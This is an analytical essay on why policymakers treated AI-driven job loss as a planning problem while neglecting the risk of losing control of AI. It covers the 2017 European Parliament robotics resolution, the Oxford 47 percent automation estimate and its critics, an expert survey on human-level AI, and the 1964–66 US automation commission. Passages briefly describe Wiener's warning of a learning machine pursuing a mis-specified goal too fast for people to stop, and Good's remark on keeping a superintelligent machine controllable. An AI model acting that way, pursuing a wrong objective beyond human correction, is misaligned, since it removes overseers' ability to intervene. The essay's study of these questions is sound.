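Many members opposed even a debate. On 15 February, the day before the vote, Reda (2017), who sat with the Greens, wrote that conservatives wanted to delete the whole clause because it mentioned a basic income. The verbatim record of that day's discussion, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), shows that the objections went well beyond that mention.

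Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, rejected "the belief that robots are going to steal everyone's job". Kallas thought a robot tax would kill innovation and drive engineers out of Europe. Michał Boni of the EPP also opposed new taxes, and preferred programmes to help workers adapt rather than a basic income. Jiří Pospíšil, another EPP member, said social questions such as a basic income had nothing to do with robots and civil law. He was arguing about which text the subject belonged in, so his objection would apply even if mass unemployment were certain.

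Delvaux had already answered most of this when she opened the discussion. She admitted that nobody could predict whether robots would destroy more jobs than they created. But many of her fellow citizens were very worried, and she thought politicians should take them seriously and prepare for several outcomes. She did not want the debate shut down before it had begun. Guillaume Balas, a French socialist, pointed out that the report only asked people to consider a basic income, not to introduce one.

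The next day Parliament deleted recital K, and with it the robot tax. It also cut the sentence calling for a debate on employment and basic income. In a statement published after the vote in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*, Delvaux complained that a "right-wing coalition" of the liberals, the EPP and the ECR had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market" and "disregarded the concerns of our citizens".

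Her complaint describes the debate fairly but overstates what Parliament removed. As adopted, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) still asks the Commission to track job losses and to study how different scenarios would affect social security. It keeps recitals on the vulnerability of lower-skilled jobs and on the risk that robotics will concentrate wealth in a few hands. Parliament did refuse to say that lost jobs might not come back, or to discuss the more expensive responses.

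Some reports exaggerated in another way. Digital Watch's *European Parliament votes against universal basic income* described the rejected idea as a proposal to introduce a basic income, although the committee had asked only for a debate. *European parliament calls for robot law, rejects robot tax* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) repeated a Reuters headline for robotics readers that left a similar impression of the tax.

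Records of the final vote conflict. The European Parliament's legislative observatory gives 451 votes in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions in *Civil law rules on robotics*. EU Reporter and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* both give 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The gap is too large to be a typing error, and the two counts may come from different ballots. Both counts in favour exceed 376, an absolute majority of the 751 members.

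### Why liability survived

The adopted text keeps all the committee's main requests on civil liability, which decides who pays when, say, a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian. Liability had been the project's purpose. Delvaux's explanatory note to the draft lists civil and commercial law and the ethics of new technologies among the legal affairs committee's responsibilities. In January 2015 the committee set up a working group, mainly to draft civil law rules on robots. When it approved the report two years later, its press release, the European Parliament's *Robots* (2017), opened with ethical standards and accidents involving driverless cars.

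Liability had opponents too. Three EPP members wanted to record that people in robotics thought it might be too early for any liability framework. Delvaux had originally wanted strict liability, under which an injured person has to prove that the robot caused the damage but not that anyone was careless. The committee left the Commission to compare strict liability with holding responsible whoever was best placed to reduce the risk. Liability stayed in the resolution partly because members made the request less demanding.

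Delvaux had suggested that the Commission consider giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons", which could make them responsible for making good the damage they caused. A study from the European Parliament's policy department warned against basing legal personality on science fiction, and members from several groups attacked the idea in the plenary debate. Parliament kept it anyway, as something for the Commission to explore "in the long run".

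Members kept electronic persons but removed a discussion of unemployment, which institutional fit explains better than a wish to cut whatever sounded far-fetched. Legal status was a familiar question for a committee that dealt with civil law. Unemployment belonged to the employment committee, which could only give an opinion on this report, and no committee was clearly responsible for the risk of losing control of AI. Political differences also explain part of the choice. A robot tax and a basic income would have redistributed money, which many liberals and conservatives opposed, whereas businesses could benefit from clear liability rules.

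According to Agence Europe, the legal affairs committee also approved another report on civil liability for AI in autumn 2020, along with one on ethics and one on intellectual property.

### Did concern about jobs displace concern about control?

In their amendments, members tended to treat the warnings about jobs and control alike. Delvaux and Dzhambazki kept warnings about both, while the three liberals tried to delete the warning about control and replace the one about jobs with more optimistic wording. Voss cut the passage on control and later spoke against including a basic income. If concern about jobs had crowded out concern about control, members who emphasised one danger should have been readier to drop the other. Instead, these members seem to have differed mainly in how much alarm they would accept in an official text.

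The plenary debate is better evidence that other concerns crowded out the risk of people losing control of AI. Laura Ferrara and Gilles Lebreton both mentioned machines surpassing human intelligence, but soon moved on to subjects such as drones, privacy and liability. Virginie Rozière, speaking for the socialists, quoted Elon Musk on the need for a universal income. Carlos Moedas, who answered for the Commission, discussed jobs and liability at some length but did not mention losing control of AI. However, the committee had already removed the explanation of that danger, so members had little text on it to debate.

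A few amendments and one debate are not enough to show how a whole parliament divided its attention, let alone how a government did. Members could support the resolution for many reasons, and it was not binding. The changes in wording also did not determine what the Commission did next. Parliament had deleted its strongest language on jobs and kept a request for research on long-term risks, but fourteen months later the Commission's own AI strategy covered jobs and not loss of control.

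## Was the evidence for job loss better? The 47 percent estimate

Mady Delvaux admitted that nobody could predict the balance of jobs lost and created, but official reports in several countries had been using Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate. No figure about loss of control was used nearly as widely. If the evidence for job loss was much stronger than the evidence for loss of control, governments had a good reason to concentrate on job loss.

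Officials also had a figure for advanced AI. The survey that the White House cited in October 2016 gave even odds of its arrival by 2040. Oxford researchers produced that figure and the 47 percent estimate at about the same time, and both depended on what a fairly small number of people thought machines would be able to do.

### From 70 opinions to 702 scores

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who works on machine learning, started with a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, where a group of machine-learning researchers helped them judge 70 occupations. They chose occupations they felt sure about, read the official description of each job, and asked whether up-to-date computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming plenty of data. They labelled the occupation 1 if it could and 0 if it couldn't. Taxi drivers, cashiers and loan officers got a 1,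 while surgeons, clergy and fashion designers got a 0.

That left more than 600 occupations without a label. To fill the gap, Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that rates the skills each occupation needs. They thought three things would hold machines back for the next decade or two: handling objects in awkward surroundings, being creative, and dealing with people. They picked nine ratings to represent these obstacles:

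- finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces
- originality, and knowledge of the fine arts
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates at speed is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

A program called a Gaussian process classifier then learned how the labels related to the ratings. It helps to picture each occupation as a point on a map, except that the map has nine dimensions instead of two. Occupations that need similar skills lie close together. The classifier gives each point a value, *f*, on the assumption that neighbours should have similar values. An occupation surrounded by 1s gets a high *f*, one surrounded by 0s gets a low *f*, and one far from any labelled occupation gets an *f* near zero. A standard formula turns *f* into a probability:

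P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

When *f* is 0, the probability is 0.5, meaning either outcome is equally likely. An *f* of 2 gives about 0.88, and an *f* of −2 gives about 0.12.

Frey and Osborne ran the classifier on 702 occupations. They included the 70 they had already labelled because they accepted that some of those labels might be wrong. Recreational therapists had the lowest estimated probability of automation, at 0.0028, and telemarketers had the highest, at 0.99.

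Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate depends on a cut-off. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was at least 0.7. These occupations employed 47 percent of the roughly 138 million workers counted in 2010. Another 19 percent were in medium-risk occupations and 33 percent in low-risk ones.

The 47 percent figure counts either every worker in an occupation or none of them, depending on whether the occupation's score passes the cut-off. It includes all heavy-truck drivers, whose job scored 0.79, but no delivery drivers, whose job scored 0.69, even though the researchers had hand-labelled delivery driving as automatable.

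Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this with a hundred random splits. It scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, so the skill ratings were enough to reproduce the researchers' opinions fairly well. The test did not show whether those opinions were correct. Even the University of Oxford, in its account of the paper's influence, claims only that the test made the results "at least self-consistent".

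### Waiters and waitresses

Waiting tables was one of the 70 occupations the researchers labelled by hand. They gave it a 0, which meant they were confident that machines could not do the whole job.

The classifier, however, gave waiters a probability of 0.94, which corresponds to an *f* of about 2.75. Frey and Osborne did not print the nine ratings for each occupation, but those for waiters must have looked more like the ratings for jobs labelled 1. Since 0.94 is well above the cut-off, the 47 percent includes every waiter in the United States, against the judgement of the people who had read the job description.

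Frey and Osborne saw this kind of reversal as a strength, because the broader pattern could correct a mistaken label. According to the University of Oxford, later events have partly vindicated the classifier, since customers at some American restaurants now order on tablets. But a tablet can't carry plates or calm a customer whose food is late, and an occupation was supposed to get a 1 only if machines could do all of it. Nine ratings can easily miss what makes a job hard for a robot, which in this case may be carrying hot soup through a crowded room.

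### What the figure left out

The 47 percent estimate concerns what machines could technically do. Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because employers may not buy a machine if workers are cheap, regulators may forbid it, or the public may refuse to use it. Their calculation also left out new jobs and cases where automating some tasks frees a worker to do others.

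Suppose a machine can do everything a cashier does but costs twice as much. The cashier's job is at high risk in the Oxford table, but it is safe for now. If the machine gets cheaper and the cashier loses the job but finds another within a month, unemployment hardly changes. Anyone who read the estimate as a forecast of 47 percent unemployment misread it, because the method could not predict any unemployment rate.

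Frey and Osborne did encourage a stronger reading in places. They described the jobs at risk as ones that could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two", and suggested treating the probabilities as a rough timeline. But the calculation did not produce a date, and the "decade or two" was their own judgement. The researchers had labelled jobs by asking about state-of-the-art equipment, and the classifier used no information about how fast technology would improve.

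### How governments used it

The University of Oxford gives the fullest account of how the 47 percent estimate was used. The university has an interest in claiming influence, but its list of users is still impressive.

Germany's labour ministry commissioned its own version of the estimate in 2015 for the Work 4.0 consultation. That same year, the Bank of England's chief economist told British trade unionists that up to 15 million jobs in the UK and 80 million in the US could be at risk. In 2016, the World Bank applied the method to developing countries and found that two-thirds of jobs there were susceptible to automation, but it expected low wages and slow adoption of technology to soften the effect.

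Britain's Taylor Review of working practices followed in 2017. The University of Oxford writes in its summary that the review used the paper's method to highlight the risk of automation, but in the longer description the review only cites the paper and recommends automation as an area to watch. One of the chief architects of Finland's basic income trial also cited the estimate, according to Williams (2020) in *Carl Benedikt Frey*, an interview for the *New Statesman*.

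The Obama administration made the most detailed use of the scores. It matched them with hourly wages and wrote in its December 2016 report that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more.

These may not be percentages of jobs. They are described that way in the chart's title, but as median probabilities on its axis label. If the axis label is right, half of low-paid jobs scored 0.83 or more, and we know only that at least half were above the 0.7 cut-off. Either way, low-paid workers looked far more exposed than well-paid ones, and the administration's case for training relied on that pattern more than on the exact numbers.

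The White House economists were more careful when they studied driving. They listed 3.7 million driving jobs and estimated how much of the work in each occupation driverless vehicles could replace. Frey and Osborne had given school-bus drivers a score of 0.89, which put all of them in the high-risk group. The White House counted only 30 to 40 percent of those jobs as threatened, because someone would still have to look after the children. In total, it estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs were threatened. It warned that the changes might take years or decades and that the estimate did not account for new jobs.

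### The OECD's 9 percent

The school-bus example points to the best-known objection, that machines take over tasks and most occupations combine several. A bookkeeper who enters invoices all day may be easier to replace than one who spends half the week explaining accounts to clients. The same objection lay behind the lower of the two German figures.

In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn tried to account for such differences. Gregory and Zierahn had also worked on the German study. The three researchers used a survey in which workers reported their tasks, and estimated how those tasks related to the Oxford scores. They then predicted a separate risk for each worker. By this method, only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk.

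In December 2016 the White House published both the 9 percent and the 47 percent estimates without choosing between them. It said either would mean serious trouble for millions of Americans if the threatened jobs disappeared. Nine percent of the workers in the Oxford data is about 12 million people.

Much of the gap between the two figures may come from cruder data behind the lower one, which isn't necessarily a correction of the higher one. Coelli and Borland (2019) take this view in *Behind the headline number*, although they are otherwise severe critics of the Oxford estimate. The survey of workers sorted people into only 39 broad occupational groups. Suppose half the workers in a group are in occupations that score 0.9 and the other half are in occupations that score 0.3. If the data can't distinguish the two halves, everyone gets a score of about 0.6, which is below the high-risk cut-off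 of 0.7. The share at high risk falls from half to zero, even though the scores for the individual occupations haven't changed.

Frey made a related complaint about a 2018 OECD study that put 10 percent of US jobs at high risk. He told Williams that the OECD had not published enough to show that differences within occupations explained the gap between its figure and his, and he called his own work "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The OECD did not respond in time for publication. Frey also said that people had misunderstood the 47 percent estimate, which covered jobs at high risk of automation, not jobs that will be automated. His complaint about the missing evidence looks reasonable, but a weakness in the OECD's figure would not show that 47 percent is right.

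### Trouble with the labels

Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, re-examined the 70 opinions the method started from. Accountants and auditors were among the occupations labelled fully automatable. Their official description lists 17 tasks, including interviewing staff, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to how a business runs. It is hard to see how anyone who read the list could conclude that machines could do all of it. Coelli and Borland suspected that the machine-learning researchers didn't know enough about the jobs, and that technologists tend to overrate the effects of technology.

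They also objected to the assumption that plenty of data would be available. Gathering information is a large part of many skilled jobs, so the researchers had in effect assumed that somebody else would do it.

Frey and Osborne had said that a need for dexterity would protect a job from machines, but in their scores, occupations that need more dexterity tend to have a higher probability of automation. Coelli and Borland blamed the hand labels, since the same pattern appeared with two simpler statistical models.

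The estimate also depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of workers at high risk using different cut-offs. They left out the self-employed, which raises the standard figure slightly.

| Cut-off | Workers at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 percent |
| 0.6 | 60 percent |
| 0.7 | 48 percent |
| 0.8 | 43 percent |
| 0.9 | 31 percent |

Any of these cut-offs would have been defensible. If Frey and Osborne had chosen 0.9, the BBC and the Bank of England would presumably have talked about a third of American jobs instead of nearly half.

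### What happened to the jobs

Coelli and Borland also compared the scores with employment changes in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. They asked only whether the scores helped explain which occupations grew faster. They did not expect the high-risk jobs to have vanished, since Frey and Osborne had never said when or whether employers would automate them.

Employment in the high-risk occupations rose by about 7 percent in those five years, compared with about 11 percent in the rest. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. When Coelli and Borland used the full range of scores instead of the cut-off, they found a clearer link between higher scores and slower growth.

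But the link between the Oxford scores and job growth mostly disappeared once the analysis accounted for an older way of classifying jobs. Since 2003, economists had sorted jobs by whether the work is routine, meaning that it follows well-defined procedures, and whether it is mainly mental or manual. Routine mental jobs, such as clerical and sales work, grew by only about 1 percent, while the other groups grew by 11 or 12 percent.

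The most striking case is personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home. They scored 0.74, yet their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. This shows that governments could learn little from a high score about where jobs would be lost. It doesn't prove the score wrong, because demand for an occupation can rise even if a machine could do the work.

Five years is a short test for a horizon of "perhaps a decade or two", which from 2013 means between 2023 and 2033. US unemployment was below 4 percent in 2023, so nothing like mass displacement had happened by the early end of that range. The test also ended before chatbots could write fluently, and those chatbots bear more directly on what the estimate was meant to measure. Frey and Osborne thought occupations that need a lot of creativity or social skill were unlikely to be automated in the next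 decade or two, and they gave writers and authors a score of 0.038. After ChatGPT appeared nine years later, writers' work turned out to be much more exposed to machines than that of many people with far higher scores, such as roofers, at 0.90, though not all writers lost their jobs.

Frey and Osborne assessed software work better in their text than in their scores. They wrote that even software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable, and that programs that learn to write code would probably surpass human programmers eventually. But their classifier gave developers of software applications a score of only 0.042.

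### The survey that officials cited

The other figure came from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies. They asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and avoided the term AGI. Respondents estimated the years by which such machines would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, assuming nothing seriously disrupted scientific work.

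The median answers were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. White House officials quoted the 2040 date. They could fairly describe it as decades away, which is how they described General AI. But they left out that the typical respondent also saw a 10 percent chance that the machines would exist by 2022, six years after the White House report.

They also left out respondents' views on what might happen next. Müller and Bostrom had asked people to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity if the machines did arrive, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, respondents gave 18 percent to the worst option, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe. The White House passage on the survey, which MIRI reproduced, contains dates and a remark that General AI would probably surpass people, but nothing about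 this danger.

The survey had serious weaknesses. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford and were presumably already interested in the subject. Another 43 came from a conference on the philosophy of AI, most of whose participants did no technical work, so it was imprecise to call the respondents "AI researchers". Only 10 percent of the Greek AI association's members replied. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the median date for even odds was 2050, and the average chance given for an existential catastrophe was 8 percent.

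Different audiences have given very different answers. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, organisers asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 percent said it would never happen. This was a harder milestone than the one Müller and Bostrom asked about, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a gap.

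Bostrom also had a stake in the subject. Müller and Bostrom record in an appendix that the invitation told people he would use the results in his book *Superintelligence*. It also said the results would appear on the website of Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which published the 47 percent estimate.

| | 47 percent estimate | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement | Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers | 170 people, many of them from AGI conferences |
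| What they judged | Whether machines could do every task in 70 occupations | When machines could do most human professions |
| Further calculation | Scores for another 632 occupations, then a cut-off | Medians and averages |
| Period | "Perhaps a decade or two" | Even odds by 2040 |
| How bad it would be | No estimate of jobs lost | An average 18 percent chance of existential catastrophe, if the machines arrive |

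The survey was also a forecast about jobs. Machines that could do the work of most professions as well as a typical person would threaten far more workers than the driverless trucks and clerical software that Frey and Osborne considered. A labour ministry that believed the survey would have had more reason to worry about employment than one that believed the 47 percent estimate.

### Why only one became a planning figure

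Each score in the Oxford estimate belonged to an occupation with an official code, so officials could break the estimate down and use the parts, as the White House did with wages and the Germans did with their own workforce. A median date of 2040 can't be broken down this way because it would be the same for every region and wage band.

The estimate also looked more like a measurement than Müller and Bostrom's result, which was plainly opinion because their respondents had typed in a year. Frey and Osborne's appendix has 702 rows, some with probabilities to four decimal places, which obscures the fact that they all derive from 70 yes-or-no opinions. The White House overlooked this in December 2016, when it wrote that Frey and Osborne had asked a panel of experts to classify occupations by how likely AI was to replace them. The experts had labelled only a tenth of the occupations, and the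 classifier had overruled some of their labels.

Officials also seem to have held the two risks to different standards of proof. Ryan Hagemann had told them that nobody could quantify the danger from runaway AI, although the survey had tried to. The council that wrote the October report called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and noted the poor record of long-range forecasts. That objection would apply equally to a forecast for the next decade or two, but the White House used the 47 percent estimate in the December report without a similar warning.

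### The best case for treating them differently

A defender of the officials could say that the quality of the two numbers hardly matters, because the case for preparing for job loss depended on neither. Machines had displaced workers many times before. Economists knew roughly who suffered and for how long, and the White House cited research finding that displaced workers still earned at least 10 percent less ten years later. The Oxford estimate only suggested which workers might be next. Nobody had ever lost control of an AI system in the relevant sense, so the argument for preparing for that risk had no similar record to draw on and depended mostly on the survey.

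People could also correct the Oxford estimate within a few years. Anyone who doubts that machines can do an accountant's job can read the list of 17 tasks. The OECD could produce a rival figure within three years, and Coelli and Borland could check the scores against employment within six. By contrast, officials reading the survey in 2016 might have had to wait until 2040 to learn whether its forecast for that year was wrong.

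The policies based on the 47 percent estimate would still have been useful even if the estimate was badly wrong. If the true figure was 9 percent, a country would still need retraining and unemployment insurance, perhaps on a smaller scale.

This is a good defence of using the Oxford scores to decide which workers to help, but a weaker reason to set the survey aside. Officials were content to plan for job loss even if the headline figure was five times too high. If the survey's 18 percent was also five times too high, machines that most respondents expected within their own or their children's lifetimes would still carry a 3 to 4 percent chance of existential catastrophe. Few governments would ignore a risk that high from a nuclear power station. The 18 percent could be a hundred times too high, since nobody had any experience to base it on, but that uncertainty is a reason to look for better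 evidence.

The history of the 47 percent estimate suggests how officials might have improved the surveys of experts. The estimate was crude when it appeared, but it became more useful because governments and the OECD had people recalculate it. As a result, the White House had a second figure to print beside the first. The council saw the value of repeating surveys of experts, but it did not recommend that anyone run a better one.

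## The US automation commission of 1964 to 1966 as a test of the institutional explanation

The US government set up an inquiry into machines and jobs in 1964, so Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate, published in 2013, cannot explain it. Computers then filled whole rooms, and businesses used them mostly for payrolls and other clerical work. If officials also focused on job loss under those conditions, part of the reason they did so in the 2010s may lie in how government works rather than in recent AI.

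Officials in the 1960s could also have studied the danger of losing control of machines. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people might be unable to stop a machine that was pursuing the wrong goal. I. J. Good's paper on the intelligence explosion appeared in 1965, while the inquiry was under way. If the institutional explanation is right, we would expect the government to have studied job loss, which already had a department, statistics and organised groups behind it, and to have left the other danger to scientists.

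### The automation scare

The US economy was in recession from April 1960 to February 1961, and unemployment rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961. "The Automation Jobless", a *Time* article of February 1961 quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reported that many labour experts put much of the blame on automation. Russell Ackoff of the Case Institute called automation the nation's second most important problem, after peace. In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for a programme to retrain several hundred thousand workers, in the speech in which he proposed landing a man on the moon.

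Some of the people alarmed knew computers well. Richard Bellman was a mathematician at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. In *On the Explosion of Automation* (1964), he called the situation "without parallel in the history of the world".

In March 1964 a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) included the chemist Linus Pauling and the student activist Tom Hayden. It described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", by which it meant the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

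The signers were most concerned with cybernation. They argued that most people can buy things only because they have jobs, but that the new machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. Displaced workers would have little to spend, so factories would make less than they could, and more people would lose their jobs. The signers thought this had already begun. Official figures showed about 4 million unemployed, but the signers estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, including many who had given up looking. They concluded that the government should guarantee everyone "an adequate income as a matter of right", a demand quoted in Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*.

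The signers also saw a worse danger, that the new weapons could obliterate civilisation, and they called peace "the supreme issue". They still concentrated on jobs, partly because they thought Americans could not debate peace reasonably until the country had fair policies on cybernation and civil rights.

The White House told the group in its reply of 6 April that the president had already asked Congress for a commission, so the memorandum did not lead to it. The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), the record of a hearing that July, reprints an even earlier resolution for a presidential commission on automation, which Senator Jacob Javits had introduced in July 1963, eight months before the memorandum. Javits was already treating automation as a matter between employers and workers. He wanted 25 members, including five from business and five from trade unions, but only two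 experts in science and technology.

### What Congress asked for

On 19 August 1964, President Johnson signed *Public Law 88-444*, which created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, with a budget of up to $1 million and a deadline of 1 January 1966. Congress asked the commission how fast technology was changing and which kinds of workers it would probably displace over the next ten years. It also asked which unmet public needs new technology could serve, and what governments should do to help displaced workers and share the costs.

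The law required the Department of Labor to provide administrative services. The heads of ten government bodies advised the commission. They included the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who dealt with the most dangerous technology of the day, but Congress made the secretaries of labour and commerce, whose departments dealt with workers and businesses, the joint chairmen of this group.

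All fourteen members of the commission came from outside government. Howard Bowen, an economist and president of the University of Iowa, was chairman. The others included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and three union leaders, including Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers. Several members ran technology companies. Thomas Watson Jr., the chairman of IBM, joined in July 1965 after another member died, but he dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them.

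### "Technology eliminates jobs, not work"

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress issued its report in February 1966. *Technology and the American Economy* rejected both complacency and the idea that the United States would soon produce so much with so few workers that paid employment would become obsolete.

The commission measured the pace of change by output per man-hour, the amount the economy produces for each hour of work. In the private economy, this had risen by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and by 3.2 percent a year from 1947 to 1965. The difference is substantial, since output per hour doubles in about 36 years at 2 percent and in about 24 at 3 percent. But much of the acceleration came from farming. Without agriculture, the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent, too small an increase to suggest a revolution.

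The commission then explained unemployment with some simple arithmetic. Suppose output per hour rises by 2.8 percent a year, the labour force grows by 1.9 percent, and average working hours fall by 0.3 percent. The economy then has to grow by about 4.4 percent a year just to keep unemployment from rising:

2.8 + 1.9 − 0.3 = 4.4

If people, companies and governments together buy less than a fully employed workforce can produce, unemployment rises, even when the machines are ordinary. The commission thought this had happened after the Korean War, when total spending grew too slowly, and it blamed "passive public policy". It wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." Technology helped determine which workers lost their jobs, while demand mostly determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

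The members had good evidence from recent events. Congress had cut taxes in early 1964, spending had risen, and unemployment had fallen, most of all among people with the least education. In 1965 the rate for workers with eight years of schooling or less dropped from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while the rate for college graduates dropped only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent. If machines had made unskilled people unemployable, the extra spending should have helped them least.

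The unemployment that had led Congress to create the commission was falling before the commission could report on it. The commission put the rate at 5.1 percent when Congress passed the law and 4.0 percent when the commission finished its report. Conversable Economist gives 5.0 percent for August 1964 and 3.8 percent for February 1966. The Vietnam War contributed to the fall, and Bowen noted that people had started to worry about inflation instead.

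### An income floor and half a million jobs

The commission found that automation was not the main cause of unemployment, but it still made ambitious proposals. It wanted the government to become an employer of last resort, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 public-service jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. It also recommended two years of free public education beyond high school, a national computer system for matching people with vacancies, and federal control of the state-run employment offices.

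The commission's boldest idea was a minimum income allowance, which it asked Congress to study seriously. Existing welfare usually fell by a dollar for every dollar a family earned, so many families gained nothing by working. Under the allowance, the payment would fall by only part of what they earned. If the floor were $3,000 a year and the allowance fell by 50 cents for each dollar of pay, a family earning $1,000 would receive $2,500 from the government and have $3,500 in total. Under the existing rules, it would have $3,000. The commission wrote that versions of the plan could cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

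Members did not present the allowance mainly as a response to automation. They wrote that the people who needed it were "not necessarily victims of technological progress", and that the country could now afford to help them. Economists including Milton Friedman and James Tobin had already worked out similar schemes. Germany's labour ministry did something similar fifty years later with its Work 4.0 consultation. In both cases, fear of machines gave people an occasion to propose social policies they wanted for other reasons. That fits the institutional explanation well, because officials and advisers were applying the remedies they already had.

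The institutional explanation accounts less well for what happened to the commission's proposals. Congress did not create the income floor or put the employment offices under federal control. President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children in 1969, and the House of Representatives passed it, but the Senate did not. In the 1970s, after unemployment had risen again, Congress did pay for several hundred thousand public-service jobs at a time, but it ended the programme in the early 1980s. Having a department, good statistics and powerful unions behind it was enough to get job loss a thorough official study, but not to get the most expensive recommendations adopted once the scare had passed.

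### The horses

The commission's members disagreed about how serious the problem was. Reuther and four others complained that the report lacked urgency. Philip Sporn, an electricity executive, thought his colleagues had said too little about the benefits of technology. Johnson had also asked the commission to consider working hours, but the members were too divided on the subject to make a recommendation.

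An earlier essay in The New York Review of Books had anticipated the commission's position, urging people to look at automation's effect on the whole economy instead of citing spectacular machines. In December 1966, however, the magazine published a sharp criticism of the commission's report. The reviewer asked readers to imagine a commission on the future of horses, appointed in 1907. Its staff would have found that the number of working horses had risen for as long as anyone could remember, and that each horse was eating more oats and working shorter hours. They would have projected the trend forward and recommended more spending to keep horses employed. But within a few decades, cars and tractors had replaced most of the horses, and no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs.

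The fable identifies a real gap in the commission's reasoning. Extra demand creates work for people only while people are the best or cheapest way to do that work. The commission had strong evidence that this was still true in 1965, but evidence from one economic recovery cannot show that it always will be. The reviewer thought the deeper question was how income would be divided between workers and the owners of machines. The commission's income floor addressed that question better than its economic analysis did, and the reviewer praised the recommendations as imaginative.

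In the commission's defense, Congress had asked it only about the next ten years, and members had some reason to think that period was predictable. A study of 20 major innovations found that, since 1945, technical discoveries had taken about 14 years to reach their first commercial use. Anything that would matter much to the economy by 1976 was therefore probably visible already. President Obama's science council cited a similar lag in 2016.

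### No trace of Wiener or Good

In his 1960 article, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", Wiener wrote about machines that learn. He warned that people might start such a machine and find that it acted too fast for them to step in, so they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they wanted. He imagined a machine that had learned to fight wars by playing war games. If the scoring rules were slightly wrong, it might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation.

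Good thought that machines cleverer than any person would more likely than not arrive before the end of the century. He wrote that the first would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The commission's report mentions neither man by name and does not describe a machine that people cannot correct or stop. In his introduction, which was not an official part of the report, Bowen listed the fears that technology had raised: annihilation by "the bomb", pollution, the strain of city life on people's personalities, and unemployment, which he thought had done most to bring about the commission. He added that nobody should think of deliberately slowing technology down.

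Two other passages come slightly closer. In a section on health care, the commission wrote that computers would help doctors with diagnosis but would not replace their judgement, which is human oversight in the everyday sense. A majority of members also wanted a standing body of private citizens to monitor social change and forecast its effects, and this body might in time have taken up a subject like Wiener's. Sporn thought it would threaten a free society. The commission also published 1,787 pages of supporting studies, including one on computers, but said it endorsed none of their findings, so any warning in them would not have been its own.

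The commission's members almost certainly knew of Wiener. He was famous, and "cybernation" was a play on cybernetics, the field he had founded. In 1949 he had written to Reuther to warn that automatic factories would cause disastrous unemployment, and Reuther had been eager to meet him. A union leader could act on that warning, for instance by bargaining over retraining or shorter hours, but it is harder to see how he could have acted on Wiener's warning about war machines.

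But the silence has other explanations. Congress had asked about the next ten years, and Good himself expected the danger he described to come later than that. Experts also disagreed. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied to Wiener in *Science* within months, arguing that machines have no will of their own. The US Chamber of Commerce was still making much the same argument to the White House in 2016.

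Wiener and Good had not asked the government for anything either. Wiener mainly wanted scientists to think further ahead about the results of their work. Good opened his paper by saying that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so an official who believed him would have funded faster progress.

### How later writers used the commission

When worries about automation returned in the 2010s, economists remembered the commission mostly as a reason for calm. A late 2014 post on the blog Conversable Economist described mentioning it to people who feared that technology was about to destroy American jobs. They usually answered that computers and robots had made everything different. The blogger was wary of that reply, since people in 1964 had also thought their own time unique. But the post also says the commission's proposals are still relevant, and calls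 this a depressing comment on fifty years of policy.

The labour economist David Autor also used the commission in both ways. In a widely read 2015 article, "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?", he quoted the commission's line that technology eliminates jobs, not work, and then pointed out how far-reaching its proposals were.

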